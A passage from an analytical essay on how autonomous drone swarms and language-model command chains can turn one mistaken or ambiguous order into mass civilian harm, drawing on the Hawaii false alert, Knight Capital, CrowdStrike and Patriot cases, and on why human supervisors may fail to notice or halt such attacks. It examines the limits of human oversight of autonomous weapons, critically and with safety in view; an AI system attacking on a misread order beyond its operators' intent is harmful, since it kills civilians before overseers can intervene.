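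### The wrong area, time or target

Even if the data are right, someone has to turn the decision into instructions that machines can use, and a small mistake at this step can move an attack a long way. Aleppo, in Syria, lies at about 36.2 degrees north and 37.2 degrees east. Swapping the two numbers gives a point near the Turkish city of Osmaniye, roughly 140 kilometres away and within range of many drones. A program that checked only whether coordinates were valid would accept the swapped pair.

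Software can misinterpret a time even when every digit is correct. Armed forces often use Coordinated Universal Time, or "Zulu" time, so that units in different time zones share a clock. Suppose Area 41 is three hours ahead of Zulu time and has a curfew until eight in the morning. The commander wants the drones to attack at six local time, when the only traffic is military. She types 06:00, but the software treats this as Zulu time, and the drones arrive at nine local time, when people are driving to work.

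The commander could also select the wrong target type. If she means to select "tracked vehicles", which would include tanks, but selects "vehicles", she adds every car in the area. This mistake may be harder to spot than a wrong area. The number 14 would put the attack in an unexpected place on her map, whereas a wrong time or target type leaves it where she expects it.

### An exercise taken for reality

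A person can also enter an order correctly but be mistaken about whether the situation is real. On 13 January 2018, the night-shift supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The recording that began the drill contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also the text of a real alert, including "this is not a drill". One day-shift officer said in a written statement that he had heard only the second phrase. At 8:07 a.m. he sent the entire state a live alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

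The other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) reports that an official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, told senators that a rule requiring a colleague's approval would therefore have prevented the alert. The day supervisor might also have stopped it, but he had misunderstood which shift would take part and was not in the room. The officer's state of mind is less certain, because he had refused to speak to the FCC when it presented its early findings, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

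Once he had sent the alert, mobile phone companies and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds. McGinnis explained that the alert systems gave them no discretion to question whether a message was mistaken. Some broadcasters did not relay it, but only because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. She said they would do so in future. Automatic forwarding makes sense in a real missile attack, when speed matters, but it would also have carried the false alert to more people.

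In Hawaii, one person's misunderstanding started a chain of correct actions. The same confusion could occur in an autonomous army. An officer might mistake an exercise for a real attack and send real drones to meet it, or he might believe he was using a simulator when his screen was connected to the real force. The second mistake may be more dangerous, because people try things in simulators that they would hesitate to do in a war, such as sending five thousand drones against a town to see how the software divides the work.

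### An accidental release

A missile can be launched without anyone deciding to attack. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed. Two days later India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the Indian Air Force instead said its court of inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed them, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. In 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile had fired because connectors were still attached to it, according to Negi's *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?* (2024).

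An accident seems much more likely than a deliberate launch, because it is hard to see what India would have gained by firing an unarmed missile on purpose and then apologising for it. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* reports that Pakistan's own military spokesman was convinced the missile was "certainly unarmed" and attributed no intentions to India. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely targeted Pakistan on purpose. One of the officers went to court, accusing the air force of blaming him unfairly. India also changed its explanation, which is a reason to treat the details with caution.

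India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officials complained that India said nothing for more than 24 hours. India's government later told the High Court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

The BrahMos case shows that a weapon can leave its launcher without any decision to attack, even in a professional force with written procedures. It doesn't show how often this happens or how a swarm would behave after an accidental launch. A cruise missile makes one impact, but if an operator accidentally released a swarm with a stored order to search an area, the drones would look for targets just as they would in a deliberate attack. Armies have good reason to keep such orders ready, since a prepared attack can start quickly, but this leaves fewer steps between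 an accident and an attack.

### Orders read too literally

An order can be correct, arrive intact, and still produce an attack that the commander would have forbidden. Suppose this time she types 41, and the drones fly to the right area with permission to attack any moving vehicle. The enemy tank crews surrender, leave their tanks, and drive towards her lines in trucks, waving white flags. The trucks are moving vehicles in Area 41, so the drones attack them.

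The commander didn't mention surrender because she would never have needed to with soldiers. They would have been trained not to attack people who have surrendered, and they would understand that her order was about an enemy still fighting. Drones apply only the conditions that people have built into them or included in the order. She could add exceptions for white flags and ambulances, but she might still forget one for the farmer who comes back for his animals.

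A machine's literalness also has advantages. An angry or frightened soldier may ignore a rule he knows, whereas software applies an exception every time it recognises the situation. Soldiers sometimes follow senseless orders too. The machine's weakness is situations that nobody anticipated, and a commander in a hurry will overlook more of them.

An order to keep attacking until a target is destroyed, like the one Swarmer's bombers follow, can also be carried out too literally. The first bomb might put a truck out of action, as the commander wanted, but smoke could hide the wreck from the camera. Software that had not registered the truck's destruction might then send another drone just as rescuers reached it.

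### Old orders that nobody withdrew

A good order can become wrong over time. Suppose the tank force leaves Area 41 and the inhabitants come home from Area 14 ten days later. If the commander's order had no end time, any drones still assigned to it would find the roads full of moving vehicles again, with families in them. The drones would still have permission to attack after the reason for it was gone, without anyone having made a new mistake.

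Someone has to remember an order before they can cancel it, and that is hard when a headquarters issues hundreds of orders and officers change shifts. The headquarters may also have issued the order more than once. If one officer numbers it 212 and another reissues it the next day as 219 with a small correction, cancelling 212 could leave 219 in force.

Even people who know that a message is wrong may not be able to withdraw it quickly. After Hawaii's false missile alert, officials realised their mistake very soon, but the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. They took 13 minutes to announce on social media that there was no missile and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. People who had taken shelter could then come out, but a swarm could finish its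 attack in 38 minutes.

A related failure occurred at Minab, where the attack order was new but relied on an outdated label. The site had been labeled a military target when it was part of the base, and nobody removed the label. An end time on the order would not have helped, because the planners would have written a new order using the same label.

### Orders in ordinary language

The commander in Area 14 entered a number on a screen. Militaries are now testing large language models that take spoken or written orders. This removes some old mistakes, since nobody has to convert a decision into codes and menu choices, but it also creates new ones.

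An order written as a sentence can leave out almost anything, including details such as area, target and time that a form could require. If an officer says "clear the road to the bridge", the model has to infer which road and bridge the officer means, whether "clear" means attacking vehicles or removing mines, and when to stop. It can usually produce some plan. A plan based on a wrong assumption can look as complete as one based on a right one, so the officer may never learn that the model had to choose between interpretations.

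Spoken orders can also be misheard. "Fourteen" and "forty" are easy to confuse in a noisy room, so radio operators usually read the digits separately. A language model with access to the evacuation plan might also catch such a slip, if its designers have built it to prompt the commander to confirm an attack on the area where the civilians had gone.

Language models can also influence an order before anyone gives it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that companies advertise them for writing military briefings and reports. If such a briefing left out a school next to a barracks, a commander could give a clear order to attack the barracks without knowing the school was there. Wood and colleagues warn against treating all military AI as one thing, because criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another. By that standard, Minab is evidence about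 databases and the software planners use with them, but it provides little evidence about language models that direct drones.

In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs relays a Wired report that the American start-up Scout AI tested Fury, its central-control program, in a closed exercise in central California. Someone entered a command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model responds) planned the mission and delegated tasks to smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters each, on a ground vehicle and drones. The smaller models then issued their own commands to the software that steers and flies the machines.

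The ground vehicle drove to its assigned position and launched the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. The system carried out the attack without human intervention in real time, though someone may have been watching who could have stopped it. Collin Otis, Scout AI's technology chief, said the software is designed to work within defined rules of engagement. The company expected the software to need at least another year of development before deployment.

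The test shows that such a chain of models can work, but not how often it would fail, and Jacobs gives no error rate. One success could come from a very reliable system or a rather poor one. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its missions, the chance that it completes *n* independent missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand missions, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> is just under 0.05. Those trials would have to resemble real wartime missions, and the engineers might have to start again after a substantial change to the model.

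Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States must put AI into its forces to stay competitive. But he also told Wired that it is difficult to verify whether models like Fury's behave reliably and securely, when civilian versions sometimes fail at much simpler tasks such as online shopping. Civilian models have been improving quickly, so the shopping example may become outdated, but his point about verification will last longer because measuring an error rate takes more trials as errors become rarer. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations their training did not cover, and an enemy has good reason to create such situations.

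Delegation adds steps where errors can occur. Suppose a system turns speech into text, text into a plan, the plan into tasks, and the tasks into commands for each machine. If each step preserved the meaning 99 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, about 96 per cent of orders (0.99<sup>4</sup>) would keep their meaning through all four steps. If a headquarters gave 200 orders a day, the meaning of about eight would change. At 99.9 per cent per step, about four would change every five days. These rates are invented, and many of the changes would be harmless, such as a slightly longer route. Real errors may also not be independent, and a later step might correct an earlier error. But a system of fairly reliable steps can still produce wrong orders regularly if people use it often enough.

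### One order with two readings

Suppose the commander tells the planning software, "Destroy enemy tanks and trucks on the river road before noon." She means enemy tanks and enemy trucks. But "enemy" could also apply only to the tanks, which would make every truck on the road a target. The road also carries food and building materials to a city, and that morning there are 6 enemy tanks, 14 enemy trucks and 180 civilian trucks on it.

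| | Enemy tanks | Enemy trucks | Civilian trucks | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading: "enemy" covers tanks and trucks | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| Wide reading: "enemy" covers only tanks | 6 | 14 | 180 | 200 |

The law of war allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An attack under the narrow reading can be lawful if the commander takes feasible precautions and does not expect excessive harm to nearby civilians. An attack under the wide reading would be unlawful whatever precautions the commander took, because it would target 180 civilian trucks.

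An officer would probably not notice the wide reading, and a good language model would probably also choose the narrow one. The meaning is more likely to change further down the chain. The planning model might interpret the order correctly but shorten it to "tanks and trucks, river road, before noon" when it sends the task to the drones. The smaller models could not detect from this task that the original order had said "enemy".

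The order might also keep the word "enemy" but the drones might be unable to apply it. Their cameras may be able to tell a truck from a tank but not an enemy truck from a civilian one, especially if the enemy drives ordinary commercial trucks. The software could then report that it cannot carry out the order, or leave the trucks alone. But it could also treat any truck on a road that the enemy uses as an enemy truck. The drones would then apply the order to civilian trucks as well, although the written order covered only enemy ones.

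Limiting generative AI to translating commands, as some defence officials proposed, would not avoid this problem entirely, because choosing between two meanings is part of translating. Showing the commander the plan before the attack would not necessarily help either. If her screen read "enemy tanks and trucks, river road, until 12:00", she would recognise her own words and approve the plan. She would be more likely to stop if the screen showed that the drones had 200 targets when she was expecting about 20.

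## How one error reaches the whole force

If the shortened order, "tanks and trucks, river road, before noon", went to two hundred helicopter crews instead of drones, some crews would fire at the first truck they saw. Others would notice sacks of flour, or a driver waving, and ask headquarters whether it really meant every truck. Those questions would probably reach the commander while most of the 180 civilian trucks were still on the road. Drones with identical software would all apply the order in the same way, without asking whether it was right.

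Scharre bases his argument about risk on this variety among people, which protects an army against mass failure. People can also disregard an order that makes no sense. If soldiers were told over the radio to attack their own side, they might suspect an enemy trick, and if the target coordinates were those of their own base, they would assume a mistake.

Differences between people protect civilians less when nobody sees anything that contradicts the order. A hundred bomber crews given the coordinates of the school in Minab, labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, would have had little reason to question the target. Soldiers also share training, rumours and superiors, and a frightened unit can fire together at the same wrong target. People can protect civilians when they are close enough to see the target and free to object, and an autonomous army has few people in that position.

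### What damage potential depends on

The amount of harm depends first on the type of weapon. Scharre compares a weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs with one that fires a taser, and adds that a weapon made to attack people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. The harm also depends on how long someone takes to correct the failure, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel. A bomber that crosses oceans with 40,000 pounds of weapons could do much more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

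Scharre then asks armies to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type operating at the same time, since they may share a flaw. An army that assessed its drones one by one would miss this total. A drone with a small charge might kill a few people at most, and its designers could reasonably call it low-risk, but ten thousand of them might have a higher total damage potential than the bomber.

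His comparison of the HARM missile and the Harpy also includes two imaginary drones. Both carry missiles, search a wide area for radars and then return to base. One sends a picture of each radar to a person and waits for approval before attacking, while the other attacks on its own. All four weapons could use the same seeker, the part that recognises a radar.

Suppose this seeker has a fault that makes it mistake civilian airport radars for enemy ones. Suppose also that an army has ten of each weapon, that each drone carries four missiles, and that people realise what is wrong when the first airport radar explodes. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Scharre's.

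| Weapon | What a person approves | Wrong attacks before people can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Each launch, at a known or likely radar | 1 |
| Harpy | Each launch, into a wide area | Up to 10 |
| Drone that waits for approval | Each attack | 1 |
| Drone that attacks by itself | The mission | Up to 40 |

The HARM crew stops launching. Even the first mistake is unlikely, because an airport radar would have to come into the missile's narrow view during its short flight. The Harpy's operators can also stop launching, but Scharre notes that they may be unable to recall Harpys already in the air. The drones that attack by themselves could keep attacking until they ran out of missiles.

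The number of wrong attacks by drones that wait for approval depends on the operator. If the operator trusts the seeker and approves every request, those drones can also make 40 wrong attacks. Scharre concedes that a person in the loop may not discover a failure until after it has happened, and he values the person mainly for limiting what happens next.

Reusable drones also create a danger that the Harpy does not. Because a Harpy cannot come back, launching one is a decision to use force. An army could send reusable drones on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, and Scharre estimates that they might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles. If one attacked without human approval, it could start a war by hitting a target that would be legitimate only in wartime.

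### Counting attacks before a halt

Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one combines several of his factors:

attacks before a halt = the smaller of *N* × *m* and *N* × *r* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of machines, *m* is the number of attacks each can make before its ammunition runs out, *r* is the number of attacks each makes per hour, and *T* is the time in hours until someone halts them. The first product is the number of attacks the force has ammunition for, and the second is the number it has time to make.

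Suppose 1,000 one-way attack drones are over Area 14. Each can strike only once, so *m* is 1, and we assume *r* is also 1. If the commander halts them after six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, they will have made 1,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 100 attacks. If she takes an hour, they will have made all 1,000. Halting them after three minutes instead of six would prevent 50 attacks, but halting them after one hour instead of two would prevent none, because every drone would already have struck.

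The size of the force matters just as much. With 10,000 drones, the first 100 attacks would take only 36 seconds. An army that grows tenfold therefore has to halt its drones ten times faster to keep the damage from a wrong order the same.

Reusable machines raise the upper limit on the number of attacks. Suppose 1,000 bombers each carry 25 small bombs, as Swarmer's can, and drop ten an hour. They would make 1,000 attacks in the first six minutes and 10,000 in an hour, and would run out of bombs after two and a half hours.

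The formula is a rough guide, because it leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that attacks begin at once and continue at a steady rate. If Area 14 is a twenty-minute flight away, a halt during the flight prevents every attack. But the drones might then arrive together and make most of their attacks within a few minutes.
- Some drones would find a target quickly and others slowly. If each drone still in the air had the same chance of finding one at any moment, averaging one per hour, the force would make about 95 attacks in six minutes and 632 in an hour. The last few drones could circle for several hours.
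- It assumes that the halt reaches every drone. If the commander sends it after six minutes and a tenth of the remaining 900 drones are out of radio contact, those 90 will keep searching. The total could rise from 100 attacks to 190.
- It assumes enough targets, and no defences. If the drones can reach only 60 vehicles, they cannot attack 1,000, though some might strike the same wreck twice.

It also counts attacks, not victims. One drone may destroy an empty car and the next a full bus.

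Once the drones are in the air, people can influence the delay *T* more than any other factor, though they may fail to notice the error, doubt what they see or lose contact with the drones. The rest of the formula is fixed by then, because the army chose the number of drones and their ammunition before launch.

### Why averages mislead

An army might respond to these risks with reliability figures. Suppose its engineers test a force of 1,000 drones and find that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making one wrong attack during a mission. The force would then average one wrong attack per mission. Some commanders might accept that, since human pilots make mistakes too.

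But the average is the same, one wrong attack per mission, whether the drones go wrong separately or together. If the errors are independent, such as dirt on one drone's camera and a loose wire in another, they will be scattered over many missions. If they come from one shared fault, such as a defect in the common software, nothing goes wrong in 999 missions out of 1,000, and in the remaining one every drone attacks the wrong target.

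| Result of one mission | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong attack | 36.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 1 wrong attack | 36.8 per cent | Never |
| 2 to 9 wrong attacks | 26.4 per cent | Never |
| 10 or more wrong attacks | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000, and then all 1,000 drones |

The figures for independent errors come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of failures in a set of independent trials. The chance that none of the 1,000 drones errs is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 36.8 per cent. The chance that all of them err independently is 0.001<sup>1,000</sup>, a decimal point followed by 2,999 zeros and a one. An army can disregard that risk but still needs to plan for a shared fault that makes every drone err.

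The more dangerous force also looks better in tests. In 100 trial missions, the drones with independent errors would make at least one wrong attack in about 63. The drones with the shared fault would have a 90 per cent chance of completing all 100 without a wrong attack, so an evaluator who saw both results would recommend the force with the shared fault.

Real forces would have both independent and shared errors, and even a small proportion of shared errors would account for most of the risk of a disaster. If a tenth of each drone's errors came from a shared fault and the rest were independent, all 1,000 drones would fail together once in 10,000 missions. That is about 900 times as often as ten or more drones would fail in the same mission if every error were independent.

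A wrong order affects every drone that obeys it, even if the drones have nothing else in common. An army could buy drones from five manufacturers, each using different image software, which would make it unlikely that all of them would mistake a tractor for a tank. But if they all obey the same command network, an order that mistakenly names Area 14 will send all of them there. To limit that kind of error, the army would have to divide the drones into separate groups that do not all act on the same order.

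### Shared faults outside the laboratory

There is no public case of a large autonomous force carrying out a single wrong order. The best-documented cases of one fault affecting many machines come from finance and office computing, where companies had to explain afterwards what went wrong.

Knight Capital was a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. In July 2012 one of its technicians installed a new program on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, but missed the eighth. The new program started when an order carried a particular signal. On the eighth server, the same signal started an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error. It is a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in which Knight neither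 admitted nor denied most of the findings.

The old program split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the customer had all the shares. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting the program, so it no longer stopped when an order was filled. On 1 August it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

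Meanwhile, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the seven servers where it worked. That left the old program running on all eight, so the fault spread from one server to the other seven.

The customers' orders were correct, so this was not quite a command error, but a drone force could split in the same way if some drones missed a software update. Those drones might attack on receiving a code that now means "search". An order to keep attacking until a target is destroyed carries a similar danger to the missing counter. The SEC found that part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending orders.

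Knight had already had a smaller accident, similar to mistaking an exercise for a real event. In October 2011 it tested its recovery procedures over a weekend, and one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could send wrong orders for different reasons, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow.

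The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 spread much more widely. CrowdStrike makes security software for companies and regularly sends every computer running it new rules for recognising attacks. That day's update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 Coordinated Universal Time.

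CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules and tests accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the software never had to look there. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and computers crashed when they tried to read something that did not exist.

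CrowdStrike had tested the feature both manually and automatically, and had released several earlier sets of rules without trouble. A program checked new rules before release, but it also expected 21 pieces of information, so it approved the faulty rule. A check offers little protection if it relies on the same wrong assumption. The format for drone orders might likewise contain a field, perhaps for a zone the drones must avoid, that testers always leave blank. The first commander to fill it in would then trigger the fault in every drone at once.

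Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Withdrawing the update did not restore the computers that had already crashed, and it took ten days for the number online to return to about 99 per cent of its usual level. CrowdStrike has since released new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, so that a fault should appear before it reaches the rest.

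Still, both companies' failures are better evidence of how fast a fault can spread than of how drones would behave. A fault that crashes a computer might make a drone fall out of the sky or never take off. That would be a military disaster, but it would probably kill far fewer civilians than a thousand drones that kept flying with the wrong target.

The military cases are smaller. Scharre writes that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and that the air force nearly lost the aircraft. His source is a retired general's remarks on CNN in 2007, so the details are less certain than those of the Knight case. If the account is right, all eight had the same defect and encountered the same trigger at almost the same time. Without a common trigger, a shared defect might appear in one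 aircraft this week and another next month, leaving time to ground the rest. An order sent to a whole army is meant to reach every unit, so it could trigger a shared defect in all of them at once.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a fault shared by American Patriot air-defence batteries led one of them to mistake a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shoot it down, killing both crew. Within two days another Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery's radar. Patriots had often "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The Army had 60 batteries in the war, and Scharre thinks that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. People put the batteries on standby after the first loss, but one that returned to readiness in April shot down an American F/A-18, for partly different reasons.

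Reports of problems with the US Navy's drone boats in 2025 are weaker evidence. According to Reuters, one boat stalled in a test off California that July, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another struck its side and leapt over its deck. Dawn, citing the same investigation, reports that in an earlier test an incident involving an autonomous boat threw the captain of a support boat into the water. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists software problems, communication failures and human error among the causes. These incidents show that the boats were unreliable, but not that one fault disabled many of them. The two that collided came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea.

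### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Engineers can repair each of these faults once they know about it, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems such repairs will never be enough to prevent accidents. His theory of "normal accidents" concerns systems that are both complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before people can intervene.

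In the standard example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, several minor faults combined in a way no one had planned for. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a second valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

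Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. He cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that had only about 500,000 lines and took enormous effort. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but in war an enemy will search for weaknesses, and an attack that works against one drone will probably work against all the identical ones.

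Other researchers replied that some "high-reliability organisations" run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their examples include the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. These organisations study small failures before they become large ones, listen to experienced people whatever their rank, and let those people depart from procedure in an emergency. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

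In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both schools start too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a weapon enters service. He blames many accidents on the way armed forces buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and its users test it near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to early concept development.

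One of his clearest examples is another Patriot failure. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot that should have stopped it had been running so long that a timing error in its software spoiled its tracking. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. The failure happened because the developers did not understand how soldiers used the weapon, not because the crew lacked discipline.

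Ding's account of the American cruiser *Vincennes* is more open to dispute. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. The ship's displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out by comparing altitude readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships with similar equipment, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. But the computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was coming in to land, which would be the kind of strange interaction Perrow described. Ding answers that designers should have foreseen the risk of automatic renumbering and added a warning. That is reasonable, although the risk is easier to see in hindsight.

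Ding cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker, which killed ten sailors, as evidence against the high-reliability school. The destroyer's commander had grown used to running the confusing navigation system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards. Here an experienced officer's freedom to work around the system made the accident more likely. Ding also points out that many of the military operations that school studied, such as non-combat flying, protected safety from competing goals, which commanders in a war cannot always do.

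His positive example is the airlift from Kabul in 2021. When the planning software began to fail under the number of flights, the Air Force team that developed it, Kessel Run, fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users. Ding admits that this was a single mission in which a mistake would have been less serious than in his other cases, and that continuous changes may not suit systems such as nuclear command. All four of his main cases are American because he had better access to records and people in the United States. Quick updates also carry the danger seen at Knight and CrowdStrike, where each failure began with a change to working software. Early advice from soldiers would make a drone army safer, but sending every new version to all its drones at once could undo much of the benefit.

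The three explanations conflict less than the debate suggests. Ding finds that poor development can produce the complexity Perrow feared and make crews less reliable. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "inevitable". Perrow's claim holds over a long enough period, but a war lasts for a limited time, so the accident rate determines whether a disaster is likely during it.

Suppose an army flies ten large drone missions a day and a shared fault sends the whole force to the wrong target once in 1,000 missions. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 97 per cent. If better design and discipline reduce the rate to one in 100,000, the chance falls below 4 per cent. But the army would need about 300,000 missions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that lower rate from trials alone, which would take more than eighty years at ten missions a day.

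## Why people may not stop the attack in time

An army can limit the damage from a wrong order if someone halts the drones soon enough. Scharre expects a delay even when a person is supervising, because messages take time to travel and the person has to realise that the system is behaving wrongly and work out a response.

Suppose the drones over Area 14 have a supervisor. She takes two minutes to notice that they are hitting civilian cars, and three more to work out that the whole force is in the wrong area. She needs four minutes to reach the commander and get permission to halt the attack, and the order takes another minute to reach the drones. With 1,000 one-way attack drones, the earlier formula gives about 167 attacks in those ten minutes. Better radios alone would help little, because even a perfect link would save only one minute.

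### Noticing

An alarm usually means a machine has departed from its instructions, for example by flying off course. The drones over Area 14 are following their instructions, so the supervisor would get no alarm. Her screen would show a successful attack, with drones arriving on time, finding vehicles and destroying them. To notice the error, she would have to look at what they are destroying or hear about it from someone on the ground.

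The operator does not have time to check every video feed, because spending three seconds on each of 1,000 feeds would take 50 minutes. If the whole force is in the wrong place, almost any feed would show a civilian car, so one or two glances might reveal the mistake. An error that affects fewer targets is much harder to catch. If one target in a hundred is civilian, she has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no civilian targets in 50 random glances.

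Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a new kind of display for drone fleets, fan-out depends on how long a drone can work by itself and how long the person needs to deal with it. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can look after about 20. If those 30 seconds are for checking a target before each attack, a force of 1,000 drones would need about 50 people, and the army would lose much of the staff saving that made it want swarms.

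For a long time, each military drone normally had at least one operator. American civil rules still forbid one person to pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex missions. *GURU* also describes work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on much larger teams. A DARPA programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, and in field studies that Adams and colleagues published in 2023, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. However, the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, and an overloaded supervisor cannot be relied on to stop a mistaken attack in time.

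*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental effort. Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time, and another 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24 with changes of up to 16.

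Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm suddenly grew by eight drones, people did worse than when it stayed the same size, and when it shrank by eight they did better. One participant said a sudden jump in numbers "increased my stress and decreased performance". After a small decrease, people tended to find the task at least as tiring as if the swarm had been that size all along, so the strain of the larger swarm seemed to linger.

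This evidence is modest. The participants were 34 members of the public working online, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a missing drone automatically. Noticing a missing drone is also different from noticing a wrong order. Still, the result is relevant to one-way attack drones, because their swarms shrink with every strike and may grow suddenly when reinforcements arrive. The researchers also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, since the number of drones a person can manage depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

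Designers try to reduce the operator's load with displays that summarise what the swarm is doing. A heat map is easier to follow than hundreds of moving dots, though Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see single drones to diagnose a fault. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of research on people who work with drone swarms, warns that software has already filtered, merged and ranked whatever the operator sees. Over Area 14, a line reading "167 vehicles destroyed" would be accurate but would not show the supervisor that some of the vehicles were buses.

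### Understanding

A burning bus on a video feed has several possible explanations. One drone may have mistaken it for a military vehicle, enemy soldiers may have been using it, or an intruder may have taken control of the drones. If the supervisor assumes the first, she may recall only that drone and leave the other 999 to continue. Knight Capital's staff similarly misdiagnosed a fault when they removed the new program from the servers where it was working.

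Automation can make the diagnosis harder. Longo cites research showing that people may need more mental effort with an automated system than without one, because they have to monitor it, interpret its results and detect its failures. He also reports that operators who only watch a swarm tend to know less about the situation and be less ready to step in. A supervisor who has seen fifty correct attacks also has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

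The Patriot shootings of 2003 show the danger of that expectation. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired and shot down a British Tornado. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer's criteria for such a missile were very broad, because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. It also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of a power fault that its own crew could not see.

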